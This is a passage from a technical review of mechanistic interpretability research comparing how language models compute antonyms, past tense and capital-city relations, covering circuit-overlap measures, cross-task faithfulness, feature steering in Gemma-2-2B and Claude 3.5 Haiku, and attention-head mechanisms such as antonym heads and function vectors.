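Adding attention to the graph may not confirm the attention explanation. If the added units are less stable than the existing ones, the overlap between "hot" and "big" could fall even though the same head handles both. An average over all attention edges can also obscure the edges most responsible for the behaviour. Among the edges that ACDC selected for only one frequency band, 75–93% were attention edges, and a disproportionate number belonged to heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely. Only 1–2% of these band-specific edges appeared in all three runs. By contrast, 85–100% of the copying mechanism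 belonged to the core shared by all five conditions.

Circuits also vary with the settings of the method used to find them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compares 330 circuits found under many different settings for one number-comparison task in GPT-2 small. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30% of the circuits, and only seven in more than 80%. The most frequent edge, from the layer 10 MLP to the output, appeared in 91.5%. A researcher who extracted the antonym circuit and the capital circuit with slightly different settings could easily mistake such variation for a difference between the relations.

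A split-half comparison gives a ceiling for circuit overlap between tasks. The researcher divides the prompts for one task in two, finds a circuit for each half, and measures how much the two circuits overlap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies this method to Gemma-3-12B. In circuits of 200 edges, any two text-judging tasks shared about half of their components or more, and the overlap between halves of a single task was at least as high. Individual edges varied more between halves than components did.

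An index also needs a floor. If two circuits each contain a random fraction $p$ of all units, their expected index is roughly

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p}{2-p}$$

which is 0.026 for 5% of the units and 0.18 for 30%. The floor can be far higher when a method favours certain units whatever the task. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, repeated extraction from one trained network gives an index of 0.78–0.80, which looks excellent until one compares it with the random baseline of 0.75–0.77.

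In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, every average overlap index between the attribution graphs for truthfulness and reasoning is below 0.07, even though the researchers picked these two concepts as the most likely to share features. Graphs for a single concept also overlapped little from one prompt to the next, so the low index between concepts may mostly reflect how much any two prompts differ, rather than show that the model handles the concepts separately.

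### Cross-task faithfulness

Researchers can also test whether a circuit found on one set of prompts still works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score a circuit $C$ by how much of the full model's performance it preserves:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in logits between the right answer and a specific wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the whole circuit disabled. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −1 for the disabled model and 3 for the circuit, the score is $(3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$. Cross-task faithfulness is the same score on prompts from another task or another version of the task.

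Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of versions in three models. They counted a transfer as failed only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the noise in their test sets.

| Result | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other version | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
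| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

The Jaccard index was almost the same whether transfer worked in both directions or in only one. It was lower where transfer failed completely, but that happened in only seven pairs. An index of 0.5 is therefore a poor indicator of whether one circuit can replace another.

In one of their tasks, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for neighbouring positions in the list overlapped by 0.60–0.76, and those for the first and eighth positions by 0.41. The circuit for the first position scored 0.93 on prompts about that position and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The task was the same throughout, so the circuits for antonym prompts could also differ simply because the key word appears at different positions.

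The copying circuits from Pythia show the opposite combination, with low overlap and almost complete transfer. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the edges recurred in all three runs. Yet across the five models, circuits' accuracy on another run's words averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the core shared by all conditions and added the edges that ACDC had selected for only one frequency band. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so the supposedly specialised edges were useful for every band.

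The result was checked without relying on extracted circuits by swapping residual-stream activations between prompts from different bands. In all models except the smallest, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time. The term "phantom specialization" describes this situation, in which the circuits look specialised but the model appears to do the same thing each time.

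A smaller experiment uses a task closer to inflection. The model is given a subject and a second noun of the opposite number, and has to choose "is" or "are" to match the subject. Circuits for subjects of different frequency again had different edges but transferred broadly in all five models. This suggests that one grammatical rule can have many valid circuits. The experiment leaves open whether the same is true of irregular past tenses, because the model only chooses between "is" and "are" and never has to retrieve a form such as "went".

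These tests should be able to detect a real difference when there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a token from earlier in the prompt or ignoring the prompt and answering from a memorised mapping. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, the circuits differed in both structure and function. The rules resemble the rival explanations for antonyms and irregular verbs, since one depends on finding something in the prompt and the other on memory. The approach could therefore plausibly distinguish those explanations in a language model, at least when the two mechanisms use separate components.

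A circuit can also transfer well across prompts without representing a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of prompts from addition and the box task. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% occurred in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A single circuit for a hundred antonym pairs could likewise contain several mechanisms and still score well on all the pairs. The same could be true of the irregular verbs in the GPT-2 study.

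Transfer scores also depend on which connections the test leaves intact. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the shared core of their copying circuits, its accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 across the five models, compared with 0.12 to 0.62 when they kept only the selected connections.

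It is harder to test whether a circuit transfers between prompts when the circuit is made of features rather than heads. A feature circuit for finding the antonym of "hot" leaves out the features that promote "small", so it would fail on "big" even if the same head processed both words. A useful test would have to keep the second prompt's item-specific features and transfer only the remaining features from the first circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not examine features inside components, and they leave open whether feature circuits have as many interchangeable versions as component circuits do.

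They cite a result by Franco and colleagues on IOI that suggests why the two levels may disagree. A head that copies names can keep the same role across sentence templates while carrying entirely different signals.

### Shared wording, depth and dictionary size

Two prompts with the same template share many tokens, and the features for those tokens raise the overlap. In their probe-prompting study, Birardi and Paulo rephrased the prompts and checked which features remained. The feature sets overlapped well above chance in all four subject areas, and the overlap was usually strongest in the early layers. For paintings, this layer pattern was weak or even reversed, which may be due to the small number of examples and a high share of error nodes.

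Overlap in early layers is weak evidence of a shared relation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* attributes the early-layer features that truthfulness and reasoning have in common to syntax and other general properties of text. The features that make the model produce an opposite presumably act later, once it has processed the question. An overlap index for the whole graph could therefore rise because two questions both begin with "The opposite of", even if the model shares no step in finding their answers. Separate indices for early, middle and late layers would show this. However, the most useful layers may depend on whether features or components are compared. In Gemma-3-12B, the overlap in components between judging tasks was concentrated in the middle and late layers.

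A feature can appear in two graphs but play a different part in each. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that belongs to the "say Austin" group for Dallas and to the "say Sacramento" group for Oakland. The Jaccard index counts it as fully shared, so they also check whether each common feature stays in its group, moves to a corresponding one or moves to an unrelated one. For antonyms, this check would distinguish a general "produce the answer now" feature from one that is merely active on both prompts.

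Pruning has a large effect on all these figures. Across Li and Subramani's models, median component reuse was 88.6% when they kept the top 10% of units and 98.0% when they kept the top 30%. When they kept the top 10% but required units in the task circuit to be present in every example, reuse fell to 38.5% on average. Neuron reuse was close to zero well before the requirement became that strict. If antonym graphs have more weak edges than capital graphs, the same threshold could remove different proportions of each.

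Unequal circuit sizes also limit the index. If one circuit has 40 units and the other 120, the index cannot exceed one third, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. In Pythia-1.4b, the copying circuits had 2,567 edges on average for the rarest words and 2,024 for the most common, which caps their index at about 0.79, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured the share of each circuit that the other contained.

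Feature splitting is another possible cause of low overlap. Li and Subramani tested for it on three tasks, using SAEs with four times as many features per layer. Reuse stayed the same on IOI and the colour questions and dropped slightly on addition. This is evidence against dictionary size as the main cause on these tasks. The result doesn't rule out splitting for antonyms, because both dictionaries may already have been large enough to split the relevant features.

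### Comparing antonyms with capitals directly

A fair comparison would use antonym, past-tense and capital prompts of the same length, with the key word in the same position, and build every graph with the same dictionary and pruning rule. Each relation would also need its own floor and ceiling. For antonyms, the floor could be the overlap between "the opposite of hot" and a similarly worded prompt about something else, such as a rhyme for "big". The ceiling could be the overlap between two phrasings of the question about "hot". One simple correction then places the observed index between the two:

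$$R = \frac{J - J_{\text{floor}}}{J_{\text{ceiling}} - J_{\text{floor}}}$$

In a made-up example, two antonym prompts have an index of 0.20 and two capital prompts have an index of 0.50. If the floor and ceiling are 0.10 and 0.30 for antonyms but 0.40 and 0.60 for capitals, $R$ is 0.5 in both cases. The difference in the raw index would then come entirely from wording and noise.

If antonyms still scored lower after this correction, the features in the graphs would vary more between antonym pairs than between capitals. The model could still use the same mechanism for every pair, since structure can vary while the computation stays the same, as it does in the copying circuits. Showing that attention is responsible for the difference would require experiments on the attention heads.

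## Tracing and steering features for antonyms and past tense

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of "antonym" MLP features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated a group of "synonym" features in their place, and the model answered with a synonym. This is the best evidence against the explanation that attention heads alone find the opposite. If they did, changing MLP features should not have this effect. However, two studies of smaller models had much less success in finding units that control the antonym relation.

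### Swapping antonyms for synonyms in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then sorted the features in the graphs by role: the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") and the language. The language features are mostly near the input and the output. The features for the operation and the operand are mostly in the middle layers, and many are active in all three languages. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, presents these shared features as a sign that Claude uses some of the same concepts whatever the language.

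The researchers intervened separately on the operation, the input word and the language. To change the operation, they took synonym features from an English prompt and activated them at the last token of each antonym prompt, while suppressing the antonym features there. The model then gave a French synonym for the French prompt and a Chinese synonym for the Chinese prompt. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features made the model give the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. Some swaps needed about four times the normal activation, so these features are probably only part of what determines the answer.

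The antonym relation therefore has its own features, at least in this model. They also work for more than one word, since the same features led to "cold" when "hot" replaced "small". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that antonym prompts share only their wording.

But the graph treats the attention patterns as fixed, and the swap does not show how the antonym features affect the answer. They might make an attention head attend to "small", or they might combine with the "small" features in a later MLP layer. Replacing them would change the answer either way, so one would have to repeat the swap with attention frozen to tell these apart.

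Nor does the graph show which heads carry the request for an antonym from the word "opposite" to the last token.

Other models also share circuitry between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports consistent circuits for equivalent questions in different languages, even in models whose training data had no dominant language. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared English and Chinese models and found evidence that both use the same circuit for the same grammatical process. These findings make the Haiku result more credible. They don't show whether different word pairs share circuitry, because translating a prompt leaves the word pair the same.

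### No single antonym neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym study with neurons instead of learned features. They used six words (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages, which gave 54 prompts. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top answers.

They then looked for neurons whose contribution depends on the language, the word or the attribute, such as temperature. Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a random prompt from a class has a higher score than a random prompt outside it:

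$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(a(x_{\text{in}}) > a(x_{\text{out}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(a(x_{\text{in}}) = a(x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's contribution. A value of 0.5 means the neuron doesn't distinguish the class at all, while 0 or 1 means it distinguishes the class perfectly. Hundreds of neurons distinguished languages, and tens distinguished words or attributes. The language neurons were at all depths but most common in the last layers. The word neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the attribute neurons were only in the middle layers.

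The table gives some examples, with each neuron's average share of the output score on prompts inside and outside the class.

| Neuron | Automatic description, shortened | Class | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, no. 1709 | German "kalter" and its variants | cold | 2.65% | 0.01% |
| Layer 14, no. 13885 | temperature units | temperature | 1.04% | 0.00% |
| Layer 16, no. 1694 | the word "hot" | hot | 1.66% | 0.00% |
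| Layer 19, no. 4804 | conjunctions of contrast | big | 0.65% | 0.02% |
| Layer 19, no. 1691 | duality or contrast | fast | −0.87% | −0.25% |

No single neuron represented the antonym relation on all prompts. For state capitals, however, Arora and colleagues found an important neuron in layer 23 that was active on all 50 questions of the Dallas kind. Changing its activation flipped the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Both results come from the same model and tracing method, so this is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison of the two relations.

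The failure to find an antonym neuron is consistent with the attention explanation, but it is weak evidence. This method also freezes attention, so it would not detect a neuron that acts only by changing attention patterns.

The AUROC search can also miss neurons that represent antonymy. All the prompts ask for antonyms, so such a neuron may contribute equally to every one, which would give it an AUROC of 0.5 for each language, word and attribute. A neuron that is active on every prompt would be a candidate, but prompts about synonyms or rhymes would be needed to tell whether it represents antonymy or just a question about a word.

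A group of neurons could also represent the relation together, as the group of features does in Haiku. The two layer 19 neurons in the table have descriptions that suggest opposition, but neither contributes across all the prompts. One contributes almost only to prompts about "big". The other contributes nothing on the size prompts and lowers the score of the top answers on the speed and temperature prompts. Their descriptions may also be wrong, since a neuron in the same model that tracks sums ending in 7 has a description about years and US presidents.

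The representation of antonymy in Llama 3.1 8B seems to be more spread out than the neuron for state capitals. That could lower the overlap between antonym graphs even if every step took place in MLP layers.

### Steering relations in Gemma-2-2B

Steering is a harder test than tracing, because the features have to make the model apply a relation that the prompt doesn't specify. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests steering on Gemma-2-2B with eleven relations. Three concern countries, three are translations of common words, and five apply to verbs. The model answered all the original questions correctly.

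To find the features for each word and each relation, they looked for features that are active together:

1. They gave the model three solved examples, such as "An antonym of throw is catch", and an unfinished one. At every layer they recorded the features of an SAE trained on the residual stream, with 16,384 features per layer.
2. They kept each feature that was among the five most active at some token.
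3. They connected two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9.
4. They removed features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, because such features are hard to interpret. Each connected group that remained became a module.
5. They set all the features in a module to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect.

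The measure in the last step was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability $p(t)$ of each next token $t$ before the change with its probability $q(t)$ afterwards:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

A person then had to decide what each module represented. For countries and translations, the researchers kept only the features that each word or relation shared across prompts. The questions about China's capital and currency produced identical China modules. Verbs took more work because the researchers had to combine several modules for each word or relation. Steering worked best with the modules found for the specific verb and relation.

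To steer the model, they asked a plain question without solved examples, switched off the module for the relation in the question, and increased every feature $i$ in the module for another relation:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \alpha\, z_i^{\max}$$

Here $z_i^{\max}$ is the highest activation they recorded for the feature and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. They could change the word in the same way, or both at once. The table shows how often the model then gave the answer that matched the new features. Each row is for the relation that the answer should follow.

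| Relation | New word, same relation | Same word, new relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Currency | 93% | 85% | 77% |
| Language of a country | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Spanish translation | 74% | 100% | 57% |
| French translation | 74% | 95% | 69% |
| German translation | 78% | 100% | 67% |
| Synonym | 61% | 0% | 2% |
| Antonym | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 61% | 0% | 0% |
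| Capitalised form | 18% | 31% | 16% |
| First letter | 57% | 81% | 79% |

Steering the model from another relation to synonyms, antonyms or past tense failed in all 32 attempts for each target, which covered eight verbs and four starting relations. The researchers chose one steering strength for all the verb relations, which might have disadvantaged some of them. When they tuned the strength separately for each relation, past tense succeeded once in 32 attempts (3.1%), while antonyms and synonyms stayed at zero.

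Changing the word often worked on the same prompts. When Deng and colleagues replaced "understand" with "break" in a question about the past tense, the most likely answer became "broke". When they tried to replace "break" and "hide" with "sink", the model answered "sought" and "slid". Both answers used the wrong verb but were still in the past tense, so the model kept applying the relation to whatever verb the features supplied.

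Steering to irregular verbs worked about as well as steering to regular ones. Averaged over all five relations, it succeeded about 50% of the time for the four irregular verbs (break, hide, sink and understand) and about 47% of the time for the four regular verbs. Success rates varied much more within each group. Among the regular verbs, they ranged from 6% for "possess" to 83% for "like".

### Do the failures point to attention heads?

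Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads are better suited to these relations. An antonym module would have no particular class of words to promote, and a past-tense module would have to cover every verb, which they think would be inefficient. They say this is consistent with work on function vectors, which are built from the outputs of a few heads. But they didn't test any heads, so their suggestion is based on the failure of the features.

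That inference is weaker than it looks because their SAEs read the residual stream. If an attention head wrote "the task is to find an antonym" into the stream, the SAEs could represent that signal as a feature. The model also recomputes its attention after each change, so a feature that directs attention could have had its normal effect.

The failure would make more sense if the heads never wrote a separate antonym signal. A head that turns "hot" into "cold" through its OV circuit writes the answer itself, leaving no general antonym feature to amplify in another prompt. The relation would lie in the head's weights and in whether the head is used. This explanation fits the results, but so do several simpler ones.

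One of them concerns the filter on common features. Past-tense verbs are so frequent in English that a general past-tense feature would probably be active on more than 1% of tokens, and the filter would then have removed the feature needed for the experiment. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found that a few high-frequency features in the last layers were enough to change the output language, so such features can matter. The filter is a less convincing explanation for antonyms, because few texts discuss them.

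Too much steering could also disrupt the model. Most failed attempts to change a verb relation produced unintelligible or irrelevant text. In two examples with past tense as the target, one starting from "include" and the other from "break", the most likely tokens included the same fragments of French and computer code. Steering seems to have disrupted the model in these cases, rather than left it answering the original question. Lower strengths didn't produce correct answers either, so excessive strength can't have been the only problem, and the modules must also have lacked something.

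Similarly, switching off the past-tense module removed the answers "broke" and "liked" from the model's top five. This suggests that the module is necessary, but part of the effect may be general damage. Switching off the verb modules also reduced accuracy on country facts to 73% and on translation to 64%, whereas switching off the country modules left accuracy on other tasks at 93% or more.

The modules didn't contain the whole relation either. In one test, the researchers switched off the modules for "antonym" and "break" and amplified those for "capitalised form" and "include". The correct answer would have been "Include", but the model wrote "Exclude", so it was still applying the antonym relation with the antonym module off. The rest of the relation could be in features outside the module or in attention heads, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Deng and colleagues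 favour features outside the module in this case, and conclude that information about the prompt's relation is spread over many layers and features.

The variety of correct answers does not fully explain why steering failed. For antonyms of "break", the researchers accepted "fix", "mend", "repair" and five other words, so the scoring was generous. Past tense has only one or two correct forms per verb, and steering failed just as completely. First letters also depend on the individual verb, but steering worked in 81% of cases, so a relation can evidently be steerable even if each word needs a different answer. However, letters are a small class of tokens, and a module that promotes them leaves less for the rest of the model to do.

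The main uncertainty is whether the researchers picked the right features, because for the verbs they had to combine modules by hand. The sample was also small. With no successes in 32 attempts, the true success rate would be below about 9% with 95% confidence if the attempts were independent, but they aren't, because the same eight verbs recur.

Replacing "antonym" with "synonym" worked in Haiku but was one of the swaps that failed in Gemma-2-2B, so the failure can't be a general fact about antonyms. Haiku is a more capable model, its prompts used adjectives instead of verbs, and the researchers chose its features by tracing their effects on the answer. Any of these differences might explain the result. Deng and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their country experiments on the larger Gemma-2-9B, but that doesn't show whether antonyms become steerable in a larger model.

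A side experiment comes closer to separating the role of attention from that of MLP layers. The researchers steered translations with transcoder features, which represent only what MLP layers write, and succeeded about 27% of the time, compared with 98% for the SAE features. On some prompts, they could switch off nearly all the most active transcoder features without changing the answer. Attention heads may have supplied much of the information about the target language, but the researchers attribute the result to the part of the MLP output that the transcoders failed to reconstruct. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because for the transcoders the researchers also changed the correlation threshold, skipped the filter on common features and found usable modules for only seven of the eleven words.

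### Past tense as vector addition

Older work on past tense points to MLP layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied the relation before attribution graphs came into use. The title refers to word2vec, a method from 2013 that represents each word as a vector. In such a space, the step from a verb to its past tense is often roughly the same for different verbs:

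$$v_{\text{walked}} - v_{\text{walk}} \approx v_{\text{sang}} - v_{\text{sing}}$$

Merullo and colleagues looked for the same kind of step inside language models with between 124 million and 176 billion parameters. Their tasks were capital cities, uppercasing and past tense, each introduced by an example in the prompt. They converted the residual stream into word predictions after each layer. In the middle of the model the top prediction was often the original word, such as "Poland", and a few layers later it was the answer, "Warsaw". A key part of the change was a vector $o$ that an MLP layer added to the stream:

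$$x_{\text{Poland}} + o \;\to\; \text{"Warsaw"}, \qquad x_{\text{China}} + o \;\to\; \text{"Beijing"}$$

The vector from one prompt had the same kind of effect when added in another. The mechanism appeared in tasks that require a fact or word form from training, but not in tasks where the model only has to copy the answer from the prompt. Past tense belongs to the first group because the prompt contains "sing" but not "sang".

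The test verbs included irregular ones. A single added vector could work for these too, even though nothing in the spelling of "go" leads to "went". If a model has "walked" and "went" as single tokens, it can learn to represent both at a similar offset from their base forms. Irregular verbs could then share more of their mechanism than pair-by-pair memorisation would suggest. An average over regular and irregular verbs can't confirm this, because the regular verbs might account for most of the success.

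This evidence weakens the claim that past tense mainly depends on attention heads, but it can be compatible with the failed steering in Gemma-2-2B. Merullo and colleagues moved the whole output of an MLP layer, while Deng and colleagues amplified only features that had passed their filters. A past-tense direction active in a lot of text would be in the whole output but missing from the filtered module. The models and prompts also differed, so this explanation still needs a test on a single model.

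Antonyms can't work by the same kind of addition, because the relation runs in both directions. Suppose that adding one vector $o$ turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot":

$$x_{\text{hot}} + o = x_{\text{cold}}, \qquad x_{\text{cold}} + o = x_{\text{hot}}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $2o = 0$, so the vector would have to be zero. The equations are idealised, since the model only needs to get close enough to the right word. Still, a vector that pushes "hot" towards "cold" pushes in the wrong direction when the prompt is about "cold". Past tense doesn't have this problem, because the model never has to turn "went" into "go" when asked for a past tense.

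Llama 3.1 8B may have no obvious antonym neuron partly because the six words in that study form three pairs, each tested in both directions. A neuron that always pushed towards "cold" would help when the prompt word is "hot" but hurt when it is "cold". The state-capital neuron avoids this problem because it can push towards capitals on every prompt.

An MLP layer could get around the problem with separate features for "hot" and "cold". The OV circuit of an attention head could instead use a single matrix that reverses the difference between the two words:

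$$M\,(x_{\text{hot}} - x_{\text{cold}}) = x_{\text{cold}} - x_{\text{hot}}$$

The algebra shows only that one head could serve many antonym pairs in both directions. A model might still use separate MLP features for each word.

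## Evidence from attention heads on antonyms and inflection

Several small language models contain an attention head whose OV matrix reverses word pairs in roughly this way. One such head, in Pythia-1b, maps a little over 60% of test words to their antonyms. In larger models, researchers have better evidence for heads that instead carry information about the relation requested in the prompt, which other components then use to find the answer.

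### Antonym heads

The search that found the Pythia-1b head covered 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters. It used 54 pairs of opposites, or 108 words. For each word $w$, the researcher took the residual stream $x_w$ after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by one head's OV matrix. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses for its final predictions, then turned the result into logits (leaving out a constant):

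$$\ell_w = W_U\,(W_O W_V)\,x_w$$

An answer counts as correct if the antonym has the highest logit among the 108 words. Random guessing would succeed about 1% of the time, so the head's 60% is a strong result. Some of the misses are reasonable, such as mapping "loud" to "soft" when the list pairs it with "quiet".

Reversing the difference between two words isn't enough to swap them, because the matrix must also keep what they share. Split a pair into a shared part $m$ and a difference $d$:

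$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_{\text{hot}} + x_{\text{cold}}), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_{\text{hot}} - x_{\text{cold}})$$

Suppose "hot" is $m + d$ and "cold" is $m - d$, where $m$ is the part the two words share. A matrix $M$ that keeps $m$ unchanged and reverses $d$ swaps the words, because $M(m+d) = m-d$ and $M(m-d) = m+d$. Such a matrix has an eigenvalue of −1 in the direction $d$. The largest eigenvalues of the Pythia-1b head are negative, with a size close to 1, and the top heads in most of the other models have similar patterns. However, attempts to isolate and manipulate the reversing directions were inconclusive.

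A head that kept $m$ but lost $d$ would promote "hot" and "cold" equally. Pythia-1b also has a head like this, which predicts words from the same category, so "north" leads to all four compass directions. The highest-scoring heads in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m only predict words from the same category, while the other 11 models appear to have real antonym heads.

The calculation shows what a head would write if it attended to the word "hot" on its own. On a real prompt, the head's QK circuit might never attend to "hot". Earlier layers will also have changed the word's representation before the head reads it, and later layers can cancel what the head writes.

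The researcher therefore also tested four models on a text that listed one pair of opposites per line. If a model relied on a head, replacing that head's output with its average would make the second word of each pair harder to predict. Replacing the top antonym head's output generally had a large effect, and in two models it had the largest effect of any head. These models seem to use their antonym heads, at least in a long list of antonyms. The test measured only the loss on antonyms, so it can't show whether the same heads matter equally for other word relations.

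The highest score was also lower in the largest Pythia and GPT-2 models tested than in the next smaller ones. The researcher guesses that larger models use several heads together. If so, looking at one head at a time would miss part of the mapping.

### Function vectors

Most other research on heads and relations uses in-context learning, where the prompt demonstrates a task with solved examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted a vector that represents the demonstrated task:

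1. They ran the model on many prompts for a task $t$ and averaged each head's output at the last token. Call this average $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task.
3. On the shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and measured how much more likely the right answer became.
4. They did this for every head and kept the small set $\mathcal{A}$ with the largest average effect over many tasks.

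The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of these heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

When Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream on an unrelated prompt, models such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J performed the task without seeing any examples of it. The tasks included producing antonyms and past-tense forms.

This was early evidence that a few heads can represent the task of producing an antonym. It is weaker evidence about which part of the model finds the antonym. The researchers add the same vector for every input word, so the vector can't contain "slow", and something else in the model has to get from "fast" to "slow".

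The result also changed how researchers understand in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had argued that induction heads, the copying heads behind the "Aunt Sally" example, are central to it. That account fits antonyms badly, because the answer "slow" need not appear anywhere in the examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads. The two sets overlapped little, and the function-vector heads were slightly deeper in the model. Disabling heads of each kind showed that in-context learning depends mainly on the function-vector heads. However, heads of each kind also had fairly high scores on the measure used to identify the other.

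*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares the original way of choosing heads with one based on how far a head's output departs from a prediction of its average behaviour. The tasks include antonyms, capitals and past tense, in Gemma-2-2B and GPT-J. With the newer method, seven to ten of the ten chosen heads stayed the same when the prompts changed (a Jaccard index of at least 0.54), so heads chosen this way are stable enough to compare between relations.

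Deng and colleagues also used Gemma-2-2B and could not steer it towards antonyms with SAE features. Steering it with function vectors and with feature modules on the same prompts would show whether the heads carry something that the features lacked.

### Heads whose outputs name the task

A function vector is hard to interpret, but some heads produce output that people can read. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, multiplied the outputs of heads by the unembedding matrix to see which words they promote. On the prompt "The antonym of push is", some heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promoted "opposite" and "reverse". The researchers call these lexical task heads. A head qualified if a word describing the task was among its ten most promoted words on at least 10% of the prompts, a lenient threshold.

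The study covered 17 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, past tense and capitals. Several heads appear in its examples for more than one task, with different words for each.

| Head | Words on one task | Words on another task |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, head 22 | antonym: "opposite", "reverse" | plural: "multiple" |
| Layer 17, head 20 | antonym: "opposite", "contrary" | synonym: "equivalent" |
| Layer 16, head 25 | capital: "cities", "towns" | producer of a product: "companies", "firms" |
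| Layer 20, head 29 | past tense: "earlier", "prior" | previous item in a sequence: "yesterday", "previous" |

A comparison of only which heads each task uses would count the first head as shared by antonyms and plurals, although it writes different signals for them. The last head seems to represent order in time more generally, with past tense as one use.

On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. Lexical task heads are mostly different from function-vector heads. Yang and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues, who found that function-vector heads mostly differ between the two styles of prompt. Two antonym prompts could therefore share few function-vector heads just because one uses the word "antonym" and the other gives examples.

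Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by averaging the heads' outputs over many prompts, which removes most of the information about particular answers. They then inserted the averages into bare prompts such as "Japan:" and scaled them up. This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, which suggests that these heads are only part of the mechanism for many tasks. Outputs from prompts about currencies did not have the same effect on the capital task, even though the two tasks share some heads.

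Some of the past-tense heads may only be copying words from the prompt. Every instruction the researchers used for this task contains "past tense", so a head that copied "past" would meet the definition. The antonym examples are more convincing, because "The antonym of push is" doesn't contain the word "opposite". Prompts made of solved examples avoid the problem for both relations.

#### From the task signal to the answer

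Yang and colleagues identified another group of heads whose outputs promote the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". They call these retrieval heads. When they scaled up the lexical task heads on prompts the model had got wrong, more retrieval heads promoted the right answer, and each promoted it more strongly.

A retrieval head that appears to find the answer may only copy it. An MLP layer could have added information about Tokyo to the residual stream at the token "Japan", along with information about the yen and the Japanese language. A later head would then promote "Tokyo" without mapping the country to its capital. The same could happen with "push" and "pull". To rule this out, researchers would have to disable the earlier MLP layers at that token or apply the retrieval head's OV matrix to the plain word, as in the search for antonym heads.

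The researchers changed the lexical task heads only at the last token. A head in a later layer computes its query from that token, but most of the content it writes there comes from the positions it attends to. The lexical task heads may therefore act mainly by changing where later heads attend, an effect that an attribution graph would omit because it treats attention as frozen. Repeating the experiment with attention frozen would show how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

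A signal that only changes where a head attends can't determine whether that head outputs the capital or the currency, just as in the "keep in mind" example. The task signal would have to make some heads attend to "Japan" and others ignore it, or a later MLP layer would have to select the right answer from the mixture. For antonyms, a word such as "opposite" in the stream could make an antonym head attend to "push". This mechanism would combine the two attention explanations, but nobody has demonstrated it in these models.

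### Past tense from examples in Gemma-2-2B

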